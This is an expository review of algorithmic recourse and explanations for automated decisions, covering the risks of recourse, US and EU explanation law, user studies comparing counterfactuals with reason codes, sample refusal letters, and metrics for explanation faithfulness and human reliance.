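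The lender still has to know how each action affects repayment, and it never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid. Ustun and colleagues suggest a less demanding check. The lender calculates how difficult recourse is when applicants can change only features that plausibly affect repayment, such as income, then repeats the calculation with easily manipulated features included. If recourse is much easier the second time, the model is rewarding manipulation.

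### When many people follow the advice

Recourse can increase a lender's errors even if every change is real. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) shows that this happens because the smallest change that reverses a decision takes people only to the threshold, where the outcome is most uncertain.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying and refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance. About ten of them would have repaid, so the lender makes ten errors. Now all 100 do just enough to get approval. If their chance of repaying really rises to 50%, about 50 will default, and the lender makes 50 errors instead of ten. If they have changed only their records, about 90 will default. For the best possible classifier, the general results are

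real improvement: increase in error rate = q × (½ − r)

no improvement: increase in error rate = q × (1 − 2r)

where q is the share of all applicants who follow the advice and r is the share of those followers who would have repaid anyway. In the example r is 0.1, so the increases are 0.4 and 0.8 for each person who follows the advice.

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. Their result is convincing for people who only change their records, but it is harder to interpret when the improvement is real. The 50% threshold suits a lender that gains as much from a good loan as it loses on a bad one. With 50 good loans and 50 bad ones, this lender breaks even, just as it did when it refused everyone. The number of people able to repay has also risen from 10 to 50. Whether the harm to the 50 who default outweighs the benefit to the other 50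 depends on how much a default harms a person, which an error rate doesn't measure. Fokkema and colleagues note that their conclusions might change if lenders and applicants valued the outcomes differently.

They tested ten classifiers on three artificial datasets, assuming that the improvements were real. On two of the datasets, errors rose for all ten. On the third, which consists of one ring of points inside another, logistic regression's errors fell from 52% to 36%, because a straight line separates rings so badly that moving people to it happened to help. On census data, using Wachter's search, errors rose from 21% to 30% for logistic regression but fell from 15% to 5% for gradient-boosted trees. Results on the Give Me Some Credit data were too variable to support a conclusion. Even the tests on real data are partly simulations, because nobody knows how real people's outcomes would have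 changed and they had to use a second model to supply them.

A lender can protect itself by making approval harder. If refused applicants can typically raise their scores by up to 1.0, it can move the threshold from 0 to 1.0. Someone who scores 0, and would previously have got a loan without any effort, must now cut their card use by 34 points first. The applicant who scores −1.0 can raise her score to 0 but will still be refused. The same people get loans as before the lender offered recourse. If their improvements are real, fewer of them default and the lender benefits; otherwise, their effort is wasted. *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023) adds that counterfactuals may still help people understand a model when they don't have to act on them.

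The lender could instead leave the threshold alone and advise people to aim well above it. In the example with 100 refused applicants, errors return to ten if everyone improves until they have a 90% chance of repaying. This protects applicants from loans they can't repay and protects the lender, but it requires a much larger change. If a score of 1.0 corresponded to a 90% chance, the applicant would have to cut her card use to 3% instead of 36%.

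## Telling the affected person the reasons and the next steps

A lender that knows which changes would reverse a refusal still has to decide what to tell the applicant. US and EU law require it to give reasons for the refusal, but not to explain how to reverse it.

### What the law requires

US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Lenders must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a lender can't leave out any principal reason, even one the applicant can't undo, such as missed payments. If an application passes the automated scoring but a loan officer turns it down, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment.

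The reasons also have to be specific. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a compliance note for lenders, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant didn't reach the qualifying score. But a reason as short as "card use" is enough, even if it doesn't give the applicant a figure to aim for.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many decisions besides credit. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This rule may apply even if an employee signs the letter. Under a 2023 ruling on the credit agency SCHUFA, which Mondaq summarises, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

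The main ruling on what the company must then disclose is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent even suggested that she was creditworthy.

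The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

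The CJEU added that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result could be sufficient. A counterfactual may therefore satisfy the GDPR, but the ruling does not require the change to be one she could make. "You would have been accepted if you were ten years older" would fit the description but give her no recourse. The court said the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view and contest the decision. For the loan applicant, that would mean disputing the missed payment or asking for a person to look at her case.

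Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right also covers decisions a person makes with the help of the system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes that these include assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 86 doesn't require the explanation to include a way of reversing the decision.

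It is unclear when this right takes effect. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in its guide *Digital Omnibus AI*. Those sections include the rule for which systems count as high-risk. An applicant can therefore argue that Article 86 already protects her, and a lender can reply that it has no high-risk system until December 2027.

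### Reasons or a target

Legislators have mostly favoured giving people reasons, while computer scientists working on recourse have mostly favoured counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three online experiments comparing the two. Participants acted as career counsellors for invented students who had been turned down for internships.

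Students had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a hidden logistic regression determined who got in. The participant read an explanation of the refusal, presented as feedback from a hiring manager, and then chose up to four courses over the next three semesters. Every course added one star. Participants earned a bonus only if the student's new application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could reapply sooner.

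The counterfactual showed one set of star ratings with which the application would have succeeded. The reason codes ranked the three most important skills to improve. The course timetable represented personal limits that a classifier does not account for. In some tasks, the student could follow the explanation and reapply after two semesters. In others, the courses in the counterfactual took three semesters, although a different combination would have worked in two.

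The table compares each alternative with reason codes, and the second figure in each pair is for reason codes. The third column covers only the tasks in which the timetable was an obstacle.

| Alternative to reason codes | Successful applications | Semesters until success | People who preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual (100 people) | 78.5% against 77.2% | 2.90 against 2.47 | 74% |
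| Feature attribution, as a bar chart (100 people) | 81.0% against 79.2% | 2.62 against 2.52 | 76% |
| Two counterfactuals (102 people) | 88.1% against 72.3% | 2.95 against 2.36 | 75% |

A single counterfactual did not lead to significantly more successful applications than reason codes. When the course timetable was an obstacle, successful applications took much longer with the counterfactual. Every successful plan took two or three semesters, so the average times imply that about half of those made with reason codes took only two, compared with about one in ten of those made with the counterfactual. Participants' comments suggest that this was because most people who saw a counterfactual followed it closely, while many who saw reason codes noticed that courses in the most important skill came too late and turned to the second most important.

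Counterfactuals did better when they happened to suit the student. When the timetable allowed the recommended courses to be completed in two semesters, people who saw one counterfactual took 2.00 semesters, compared with 2.08 for those who saw reason codes. In the third experiment, some tasks came with two counterfactuals, only one of which could be completed quickly. Participants usually chose the quicker one and averaged 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 with reason codes.

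Bar charts showing how much each skill mattered made no significant difference to participants' success. They slowed people down slightly when the timetable was awkward, apparently because a long bar led some of them to wait for courses in the top skill.

Showing participants two counterfactuals produced the clearest gain in successful applications, nearly 16 percentage points over reason codes, but when the timetable was awkward, almost all the successful plans took three semesters. The better explanation in that case depends on whether another refusal or another semester would hurt the student more. Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, even where they did better with reason codes.

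Lenders may still need to give applicants more than a list of reasons, for two reasons. First, Upadhyay and colleagues designed the awkward timetables to make the counterfactual's route slow, so their study shows that a single target can mislead people but not how often it does. Second, the study's reason codes were more helpful than those in a typical refusal letter, because they named skills to improve and participants knew that each course was worth exactly one star. A loan applicant who reads "card use" doesn't know how much repaying a tenth of her card limit would help.

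### Suggesting actions

A letter can also suggest ways of reaching the target. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) asked 54 people to imagine being loan officers. For each of 15 decisions, the participants ranked three explanations by how suitable they were to send to the customer. One gave only the target, for example an income above $42,000. The second added a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, and the third added a general one, such as reducing total debt.

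The version with a specific action received 49% of the 810 first choices, the version with a general action 26%, and the version with only the target 25%. These are shares of choices, so they don't show that half of the participants always wanted specific actions. Six of the 15 decisions were approvals, where the customer had nothing to reverse.

In one exception to the average result, a customer called Evan earned $30,000 and needed $42,000, and the suggestions were to change jobs, find a second job or get a promotion. Many participants found this condescending or impolite and preferred to see only the target income. One wrote, "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done". Financial advice websites make the same suggestions, but people may react differently when the suggestions come from a bank that has just refused them. Participants did not react the same way to the suggestion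 of paying off a car loan, so a lender might suggest actions for debts and give only the target figure for income.

Loan officers are not the ones who have to act on the letter. For Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, 42 people imagined being loan applicants and rated explanations on seven questions:

1. Is the information clear?
2. Does it help me understand the reasons for the decision?
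3. Is it relevant to my circumstances?
4. Is it socially appropriate?
5. Does it let me identify and correct misunderstandings about my situation?
6. Does it let me identify at least one feasible action?
7. Does it let me break an action down into steps?

Explanations with specific actions scored significantly higher than counterfactuals only on the second and seventh questions. The two did not differ significantly on whether people could find a feasible action. One participant said that an average person would know how to improve a credit score. Other participants, who chose between pairs of explanations, found specific actions more actionable than counterfactuals, and counterfactuals more actionable than a typical case from the data.

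A lender could use the seven questions to compare drafts of a letter cheaply, but the ratings measure only how actionable people think an explanation is. Someone given imaginary finances can't really judge whether advice fits their circumstances. Nobody has yet checked whether higher-rated explanations lead more people to act.

Advice can also change how people feel about a refusal. Langer and Valera, in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, had 138 people imagine that five banks had rejected them for a home loan. One bank's letter gave no explanation, and two gave only a reason, such as "due to insufficient monthly income". The other two said that their chance of approval would be higher with 10% more income or with a 10% smaller loan. Participants reacted better to any explanation than to none, and better to advice than to a reason alone.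 This held for how fair they found the decision, how well informed they felt, how just the procedure seemed and how attractive they found the bank.

As the researchers expected, participants thought asking for a smaller loan would be easier than earning more. Yet the letter suggesting a smaller loan made the bank less attractive and didn't make the decision seem fairer. A smaller loan may not be enough to buy the house. Each participant also read all five letters, which made the differences more noticeable than they would be to someone who receives only one.

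None of these letters could reflect what a particular applicant can do. In *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024), people in the role of rejected applicants told a program their limits, and it suggested up to three sets of changes. They could rule out a change, set a maximum, such as $200 more income a year, or weight each feature by how hard it was to change. Participants preferred stating limits to assigning weights and found it less demanding. They also used the program to explore what else might work. Some did not find every option useful, so a lender could begin by asking only "What can't you change?" This would address the problem in the internship experiments, where the recommended route did not account for the timetable.

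### Single figures and ranges

Most counterfactuals give one value for each feature, such as card use of 36%. A reader may wonder whether 30% would also do, or whether the figure has to be exactly 36%. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared single values with ranges in an experiment with 252 people. Those who saw ranges understood the decision system better, both on an objective measure and in their own opinion, and were more confident in their answers. How the counterfactual was presented affected how long people took to respond, but not how much they understood. Participants also wanted to know why the suggested changes would matter, which a counterfactual alone doesn't explain.

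A more recent experiment gives ranges weaker support. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 people to see a model's house-price predictions with importance scores, single-point counterfactuals, ranges or no explanation. Only the group shown ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group shown no explanation. The researchers describe ranges as superior, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so single points may be nearly as good.

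Participants then estimated, without the model's help, what it would predict for further houses. None of the explanations made a significant difference. This part of the experiment is closest to what a refused applicant has to do, since she must anticipate how the classifier will treat her changed record. VanNostrand and colleagues' results are still the better guide for a refusal letter, because they studied how people understand decisions about applicants rather than how they estimate house prices.

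Ranges are easy to state for the loan formula, where any card use from 0% to 36% would have led to approval. For other classifiers, the lender has to check the whole range first, because it could include values that lead to refusal. In Cheon and colleagues' example, the model would have approved an applicant at 66% card use but refused the same applicant at 55%.

### Developers who have to write the explanation

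Laws that call for intelligible or meaningful explanations depend on somebody in the company being able to write them. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* with 194 graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, most of whom had worked or interned in the field. The students had to write general information for users of a hypothetical medical device and an explanation of a single result. The device grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender. The researchers designed the task to take about eight hours.

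In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy. Some versions were a one-sentence request for clear, timely and accessible explanations, while others added a detailed list of requirements. The versions also differed in whether they gave a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity. These differences had little effect on what students provided. Students mostly supplied what they already knew how to produce, such as accuracy figures, and many claimed to have met requirements that they plainly hadn't.

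In the second experiment, another 70 students knew that their grades depended on following the policy. They met more of its requirements, but only 20% reported which personal data the device had used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm. The policy required text for untrained readers to be at an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old. Across both experiments, only four explanations of individual results met this standard.

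Almost every explanation of a single result in the first experiment included an image with highlighted regions, often with no indication of what the regions meant. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. The researchers judged that 88% of all solutions would probably make no sense to users without machine learning expertise. Stricter grading did not improve this, but it got more students to consider how people would use the device, probably because they had to write about its limits and possible harms.

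One of the few good explanations told the patient in plain words, without a heat map, that the scan showed a serious condition, what that condition could do to their sight, and that they should see an eye specialist urgently. Medical staff the researchers consulted wanted even less detail than the better explanations contained.

The students had no training in communicating with patients and no patients to consult, and the researchers judged the explanations themselves instead of trying them out on patients. A medical company would have more expertise. Still, a lender that has its classifier's developers write the explanations should expect similar problems. One student protested, "Perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts". The sensible response is to give the job to someone who has those skills, and to have people outside the company read the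 drafts.

### Two letters to the loan applicant

A weak letter to the applicant in the loan example might read:

> We assessed your application automatically and cannot approve it. The main reasons are how much of your revolving credit limit you are using and your late payments. We would have approved your application if your income had been 65,000. To improve your chances in future, we suggest looking for a better-paid job.

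Everything in it about the formula is true, and its list of reasons is probably specific enough for US law. A better letter would be:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer system scored it using your income, how much of your credit card limit you use, and your missed payments. Compared with our average applicant, what counted against you most was using 70% of your card limit, followed by one missed payment and then your income of 40,000. With everything else the same, we would have approved the loan if you were using 36% of your card limit or less, or if you were using 50% or less and your income was at least 50,000. You could lower your card use by paying off part of the balance, or by paying for some purchases with a debit card. If neither option suits you, you can call us and tell us what you can't change, and we will look for another. If the missed payment is a mistake,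 you can tell us and we will check it. Correcting it would not be enough by itself, but you would then qualify by using 53% of your limit or less. We will use the same rules for any new application you make before 30 June. You can also ask for a member of staff to review this decision.

The 53% figure comes from the same formula. Without the missed payment, her score would be 1.6 − 0.03 × 53 = +0.01. Some of the differences between the letters are much better supported than others.

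| Difference in the better letter | Support |
|---|---|
| Reasons in order of importance | Upadhyay and colleagues: an ordered list helped people find a quicker route when the single target did not suit the student |
| Two options instead of one | Upadhyay and colleagues: two counterfactuals led to more successful applications than reason codes |
| "36% or less" instead of one exact figure | VanNostrand and colleagues: people understood ranges better |
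| Suggestions for lowering card use, but no career advice | The imaginary loan officers of 2021 usually preferred specific actions, but many found advice to earn more condescending |
| An invitation to say what she can't change | The 2024 customisation study: people preferred stating limits to weighting features |
| Everyday words | Nahar and colleagues: specialist language was the most common fault, though they didn't test plain wording on patients |
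| A way to correct the record or get a review | The CJEU's account of what the right to an explanation is for; no experiment |
| A date until which the rules stay the same | The risk that the lender changes its model or threshold; no experiment |

Nobody has tested these features together, and they may interfere with one another. In the internship experiments, most people who saw a counterfactual followed it closely, so the applicant may go straight to the two options and ignore the ordered reasons that would help her find a third option. The better letter is also several times as long as the weak one, and some people will stop reading before they reach the part about mistakes.

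The larger gap in the evidence is what happens after the applicant reads the letter. In the internship experiments, a participant only had to select a course for the student to gain a star. The applicant has to find the money to pay down her card, perhaps over many months, while keeping her income steady. None of these studies tracked whether people refused by a real lender made the changes, reapplied and got the loan.

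## Measuring the quality of an explanation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels, where the tests that cost more come closer to measuring what the tester wants to know. For example, a lender that has drafted two versions of a letter to refused applicants could check the figures in each against its formula, ask people which version they prefer, or, at the greatest cost, count how many recipients later get a loan.

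| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program deletes the features an explanation names and records how the prediction changes |
| Human-grounded | Volunteers, on a simplified task | People read an explanation and guess the model's output |
| Application-grounded | Real users, on the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the explanation |

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend tests without people mainly for kinds of explanation that experiments with people have already supported. Researchers often skip those experiments. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 review in which only 21% of studies of counterfactual methods had tested their method on users.

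### Deleting the reasons

The usual test of a feature attribution's faithfulness is to delete the features it ranks highest and see how much the prediction changes. Sarpong and Commey describe two versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction from removing the top features, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop from keeping only those features, and should be small.

In a longer version, a program deletes the features one at a time, starting with the most important, and plots the prediction after each step. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines the deletion score as the area under this curve. A low score is good because it means the prediction dropped sharply early on. The insertion score is the area under the curve when the program instead starts from a blank record and adds the most important features first, so a high score is good.

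The program has to replace each deleted value, and the result depends on the replacement. The table shows the test for the refused loan applicant, whose score is −1.0. Deleting true reasons for a refusal should raise the score, and the better ranking raises it sooner. SHAP's ranking comes from comparing her with the average applicant. Each cell gives her score after one deletion and after two.

| Replacement for each deleted value | SHAP's order: card use, missed payments, income | LIME's order: missed payments, income, card use |
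|---|---|---|
| The average applicant's value | +0.2, then +0.7 | −0.5, then −0.1 |
| The higher earner's value | −0.7, then −0.2 | −0.5, then +0.3 |
| A value one unit better | −0.97, then −0.47 | −0.5, then −0.46 |

SHAP scores better than LIME only when the test uses the same average applicant that SHAP used as its reference. LIME scores better in the other two tests, although the formula, the applicant and both explanations are the same in all three.

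In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for any linear model, which explanation method scores best depends on what replaces the deleted values. Replacing values with zero favours methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, while adding random noise favours methods that report the weights alone. They also ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs, and found that their ranking changed with the replacement.

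Insertion gave steadier rankings, but about 80% of the insertion score came from heavily altered images unlike those the classifier had trained on. The steadier rankings may therefore show only which method restores a recognisable image fastest. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic, so Picard and colleagues compute a replacement for each classifier.

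*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) handles the problem by running the test with two kinds of replacement. It also uses a measure closer to a decision, the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class. For the loan applicant, replacing card use alone with the average applicant's value is enough to change the class.

Sarpong and Commey also mention checking whether the shares add up to the difference between the score and the reference score. SHAP's shares do so by construction, so SHAP passes this check even if its reference makes no sense.

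Even a perfect result on these tests shows only that the explanation matches the classifier. If the classifier wrongly refused someone, a faithful explanation gives the reviewer the bad reasons for the refusal, and the reviewer still has to recognise them as bad.

### Stability

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento et al., 2021) lists stability among the properties researchers commonly measure. An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar cases. LIME relies on random samples, so two runs on the same applicant can give different reasons, which a stability test would detect.

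But classifiers can treat similar cases differently. In the version of the loan formula that subtracts another 0.6 when an applicant has missed a payment and used more than half their card limit, SHAP's share for the missed payment is −0.8 at 51% card use and −0.5 at 49%. An explanation that smoothed out this difference would be less accurate. A program that blamed every refusal on income would also be perfectly stable, even when other factors caused the refusal.

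### Scoring a counterfactual

*CEL* (2026), a software library for comparing counterfactual methods, scores them on four properties. Validity is whether the changed record gets the desired prediction. Proximity is the distance between the changed record and the original, and sparsity is the share of features changed. Plausibility is how probable the changed record is under a statistical model of the data. The table applies the first three to the loan applicant, dividing each change by the typical variation used earlier: 10,000 for income, 20 points for card use and one missed payment.

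| Changed record | Valid | Distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use of 36% | Yes | 1.7 | 1 of 3 |
| Income of 65,000 | Yes | 2.5 | 1 of 3 |
| Income of 50,000 and card use of 50% | Yes | 2.0 | 2 of 3 |
| No missed payment | No | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |

Validity is the only indispensable measure of a counterfactual, because one that leaves the applicant refused is false. However, it holds only for the current model and threshold. Distance depends on how the features are scaled, and one very large change scores better on sparsity than two small ones. A counterfactual is plausible if the record it describes resembles other people's, but the applicant may still be unable to reach it. For example, an applicant who has missed a payment can't match the records of the many approved applicants who never have.

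All four scores also depend only on the record she ends up with, not on the steps she takes to reach it. Paying off half her balance scores the same as opening a second card and leaving it unused, because both bring her card use to 35%.

### Whether people agree with the scores

Choudhury and colleagues tested whether distance and sparsity match people's preferences between counterfactuals. Twenty online workers imagined being refused a loan in 20 scenarios and chose between two counterfactuals for each. They preferred the closer one in 63.81% of cases and the one with fewer changes in 69.51%.

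These figures are hard to apply to counterfactuals in general, because the researchers picked pairs on which two measures disagreed. In each pair, one option was closer by plain distance, and the other was closer by a distance that gave more weight to features the researchers thought were harder to change. Participants chose the second kind, which the researchers considered easier, only 36.29% of the time. Their comments showed that they disagreed with the weights and with each other. One participant would rather have changed jobs than asked for a smaller loan.

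The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, each person made 25 choices, from which the researchers estimated that person's own weights:

weighted distance = sum over features k of w(k) × |change in k| / range of k

In the second, participants chose between new pairs, and 80.2% of the time they preferred the option that was closer by their own weights. A model that also allowed for the largest change each person would accept in a feature predicted 84.37% of choices. Rawal and Lakkaraju had proposed estimating personal weights from such choices but had tested the method only in simulations, so this is useful evidence that real people's choices are consistent enough to learn from. However, the loans were imaginary, and participants only had to choose changes such as a raise in an interview, which is much easier than achieving them.

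*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic scores with ratings from 167 people. Participants rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on five questions, including whether the explanation was plausible and whether it was satisfying. The correlations between scores and ratings were generally weak and varied by dataset. Combining several scores didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings and often made them worse.

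The study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, enough to detect a strong correlation but not a modest one. The average ratings also hardly differed between counterfactuals, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale, so there was little variation for the scores to predict. Still, the study should have detected a correlation for any score good enough to replace asking people.

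People's answers to the five questions were so strongly correlated that a single factor explained 74.1% of the variation, so asking more questions may add less than it seems to. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses a dataset in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on eight qualities, including feasibility, fairness and trust. Such data can show which qualities correlate with satisfaction, but developers still have to collect ratings to use the result.

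For now, automatic scores are best for discarding bad explanations, such as counterfactuals that don't change the prediction or feature rankings that vary from run to run. They are a poor basis for choosing among the rest.

### What clinicians' ratings show

Ratings and preferences are easy to collect, and recent studies have collected them from the professionals who would use the explanations. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five invented hospital patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. Each case came with a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule. Clinicians agreed more strongly that the attribution had increased their trust in the model (0.54 on a scale from −2 to +2) than that the counterfactual (0.37) or the rule (0.30) had. They also said the attribution helped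 them most to understand the model.

Besides asking for opinions, the study had clinicians rank the five features they thought mattered most for the patient's risk, before and after each explanation. Attributions changed an average of 0.81 places in the ranking, rules 0.68 and counterfactuals 0.54. So the explanations affected clinicians' thinking, but the study can't show whether they improved it, because nobody had to decide on a treatment and the researchers had designed all five patients to be at high risk. Whether an explanation that increases trust helps or harms depends on whether the model is right.

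In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, each review ten real COVID-19 cases with predictions of whether the patient needed a hospital bed. Each prediction came with SHAP values, a decision tree built around the case, and the output of a separate readable model. The clinicians liked SHAP best and found it the easiest to understand. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of all the predictions were wrong.

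Even if the clinicians accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. Bergomi and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians relied too heavily on the system. They may well be right, but the study can't show that the explanations caused this, because no group saw predictions without explanations. Moreover, "wrong" meant that a prediction differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been mistaken.

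Such studies show whether clinicians will read an explanation and in what form. In Brown and colleagues' study, 30 of 39 clinicians preferred a short list of features to a complete one, and 18 wanted several kinds of explanation together. In the Pavia study, two clinicians thought aloud as they worked. Both spent about 17 seconds on SHAP and more than 30 on the tree, and often skipped the readable model. The emergency physician liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts emergency doctors use. A hospital could use these findings to design a screen, but would then have to test whether it improves decisions.

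### Predicting the model's output

Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest testing whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model does. In forward simulation, a loan officer reads an explanation and an application and predicts whether the model will approve the loan. In counterfactual simulation, the officer also sees the model's decision and says what would have to change in the application to reverse that decision.

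These tests measure understanding more objectively than ratings do, but a reviewer's job is different. An officer who correctly predicts that the model will refuse an applicant still doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither people's success at predicting the model nor their opinions of the explanations indicated how well they did on the actual decision task. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what affected people have to do.

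### Accuracy and reliance in 100 cases

The most direct measure of an explanation's quality is how often reviewers who see it decide correctly, but accuracy may not show how they reach their decisions. Suppose two groups of reviewers make yes-or-no decisions on 100 cases, and the model is right in 80 of them. One group sees only the predictions, and the other also sees explanations.

| | Predictions only | With explanations | Model alone |
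|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed, of 80 | 60 (75%) | 70 (87.5%) | 80 (100%) |
| Wrong predictions followed, of 20 | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) | 20 (100%) |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 76 | 80 |
| Gap between the two rates | 35 points | 17.5 points | 0 points |

The measures are:

accuracy = (right predictions followed + wrong predictions overridden) / all cases

over-reliance = wrong predictions followed / all wrong predictions

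under-reliance = right predictions overridden / all right predictions

gap = right predictions followed / all right predictions − over-reliance

With explanations, reviewers' accuracy rises from 72% to 76% and under-reliance falls from 25% to 12.5%, but over-reliance rises from 40% to 70%. The gap between how often reviewers follow right predictions and how often they follow wrong ones halves, so they have become worse at telling the two apart. Their accuracy improves only because they follow the model more often and the model is usually right.

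Tossing a coin would have had the same average effect as the explanations. The prediction-only group overrode 32 predictions, of which 20 were right and 12 were wrong. If they had tossed a coin for each of these and followed the model on heads, they would on average have followed 10 more right predictions and 6 more wrong ones, which would give the figures in the second column.

Each group makes fewer correct decisions than the model alone because its reviewers override more right predictions than wrong ones. The gap can't replace accuracy as a measure, since the model alone has a gap of zero but makes the most correct decisions.

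Which column is best also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If following a wrong prediction does three times as much harm as overriding a right one, the total harm is 20 + 3 × 8 = 44 with predictions only, 10 + 3 × 14 = 52 with explanations, and 3 × 20 = 60 for the model alone. This ranking is the reverse of the one when both mistakes do equal harm.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that researchers had not settled on one set of measures. The review distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. People may distrust a system and still have to use it. How often people agree with the model is a poor measure of appropriate reliance, because it includes cases where they would have reached the same answer without the model.

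Twenty of the studies dealt with this by asking people for their own answers before showing them the model's. Suppose the reviewers with explanations had also answered first. On the 80 right predictions, their first answer was right in 50 cases, and they corrected 20 of the other 30 after seeing the prediction. On the 20 wrong predictions, their first answer matched the model's mistake in 6 cases and was right in the other 14, and they kept the right answer in 6 of those 14.

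reliance on the model when it can help = 20 / 30 = 67%

reliance on oneself when the model is wrong = 6 / 14 = 43%

The model therefore caused only 8 of the 14 mistakes they made when following wrong predictions. However, committing to an answer first may make people think harder about the case, so the results may not apply to an office where the prediction is on the screen from the start.

### Isolating the effect of the explanation

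An experiment can show that an explanation improved people's judgements only if it includes a condition in which they see the prediction alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a study by Lundberg and colleagues in which five anaesthetists judged patients' risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. The predictions might account for the whole improvement, because nobody saw them without the explanations.

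A placebo explanation, such as a list of randomly chosen features, makes the comparison stricter. If the placebo works as well as the real explanation, the real one's content isn't what helps. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing a program's explanations with ones written by people, to show how much the program's could improve.

### A task that participants can solve

Many experiments conclude that people relied too much or too little on a model without having given them the information they needed to do better. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) reviews 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 39 set a task with a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information for even a perfect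 reasoner to find the best decision.

Their main example is an invented experiment in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays. The researchers tell participants that the model is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late. Suppose the model catches 80% of delays and wrongly flags 20% of punctual flights. If half of all flights are late, a flagged flight has an 80% chance of delay. If only 10% are late, the chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 31%, and someone who loses as much by skipping a punctual flight as by booking a late one should book the flight anyway. Participants who don't know how often flights are late can't tell whether following the model is a mistake, so the researchers shouldn't count it as one.

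Hullman and colleagues want participants to know which actions they can take, what the possible outcomes are, how the researchers will score their decisions, and how the information on the screen relates to the outcomes. A decision should count as good if it was the best one given that information. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely hasn't made a mistake, even if it stays dry.

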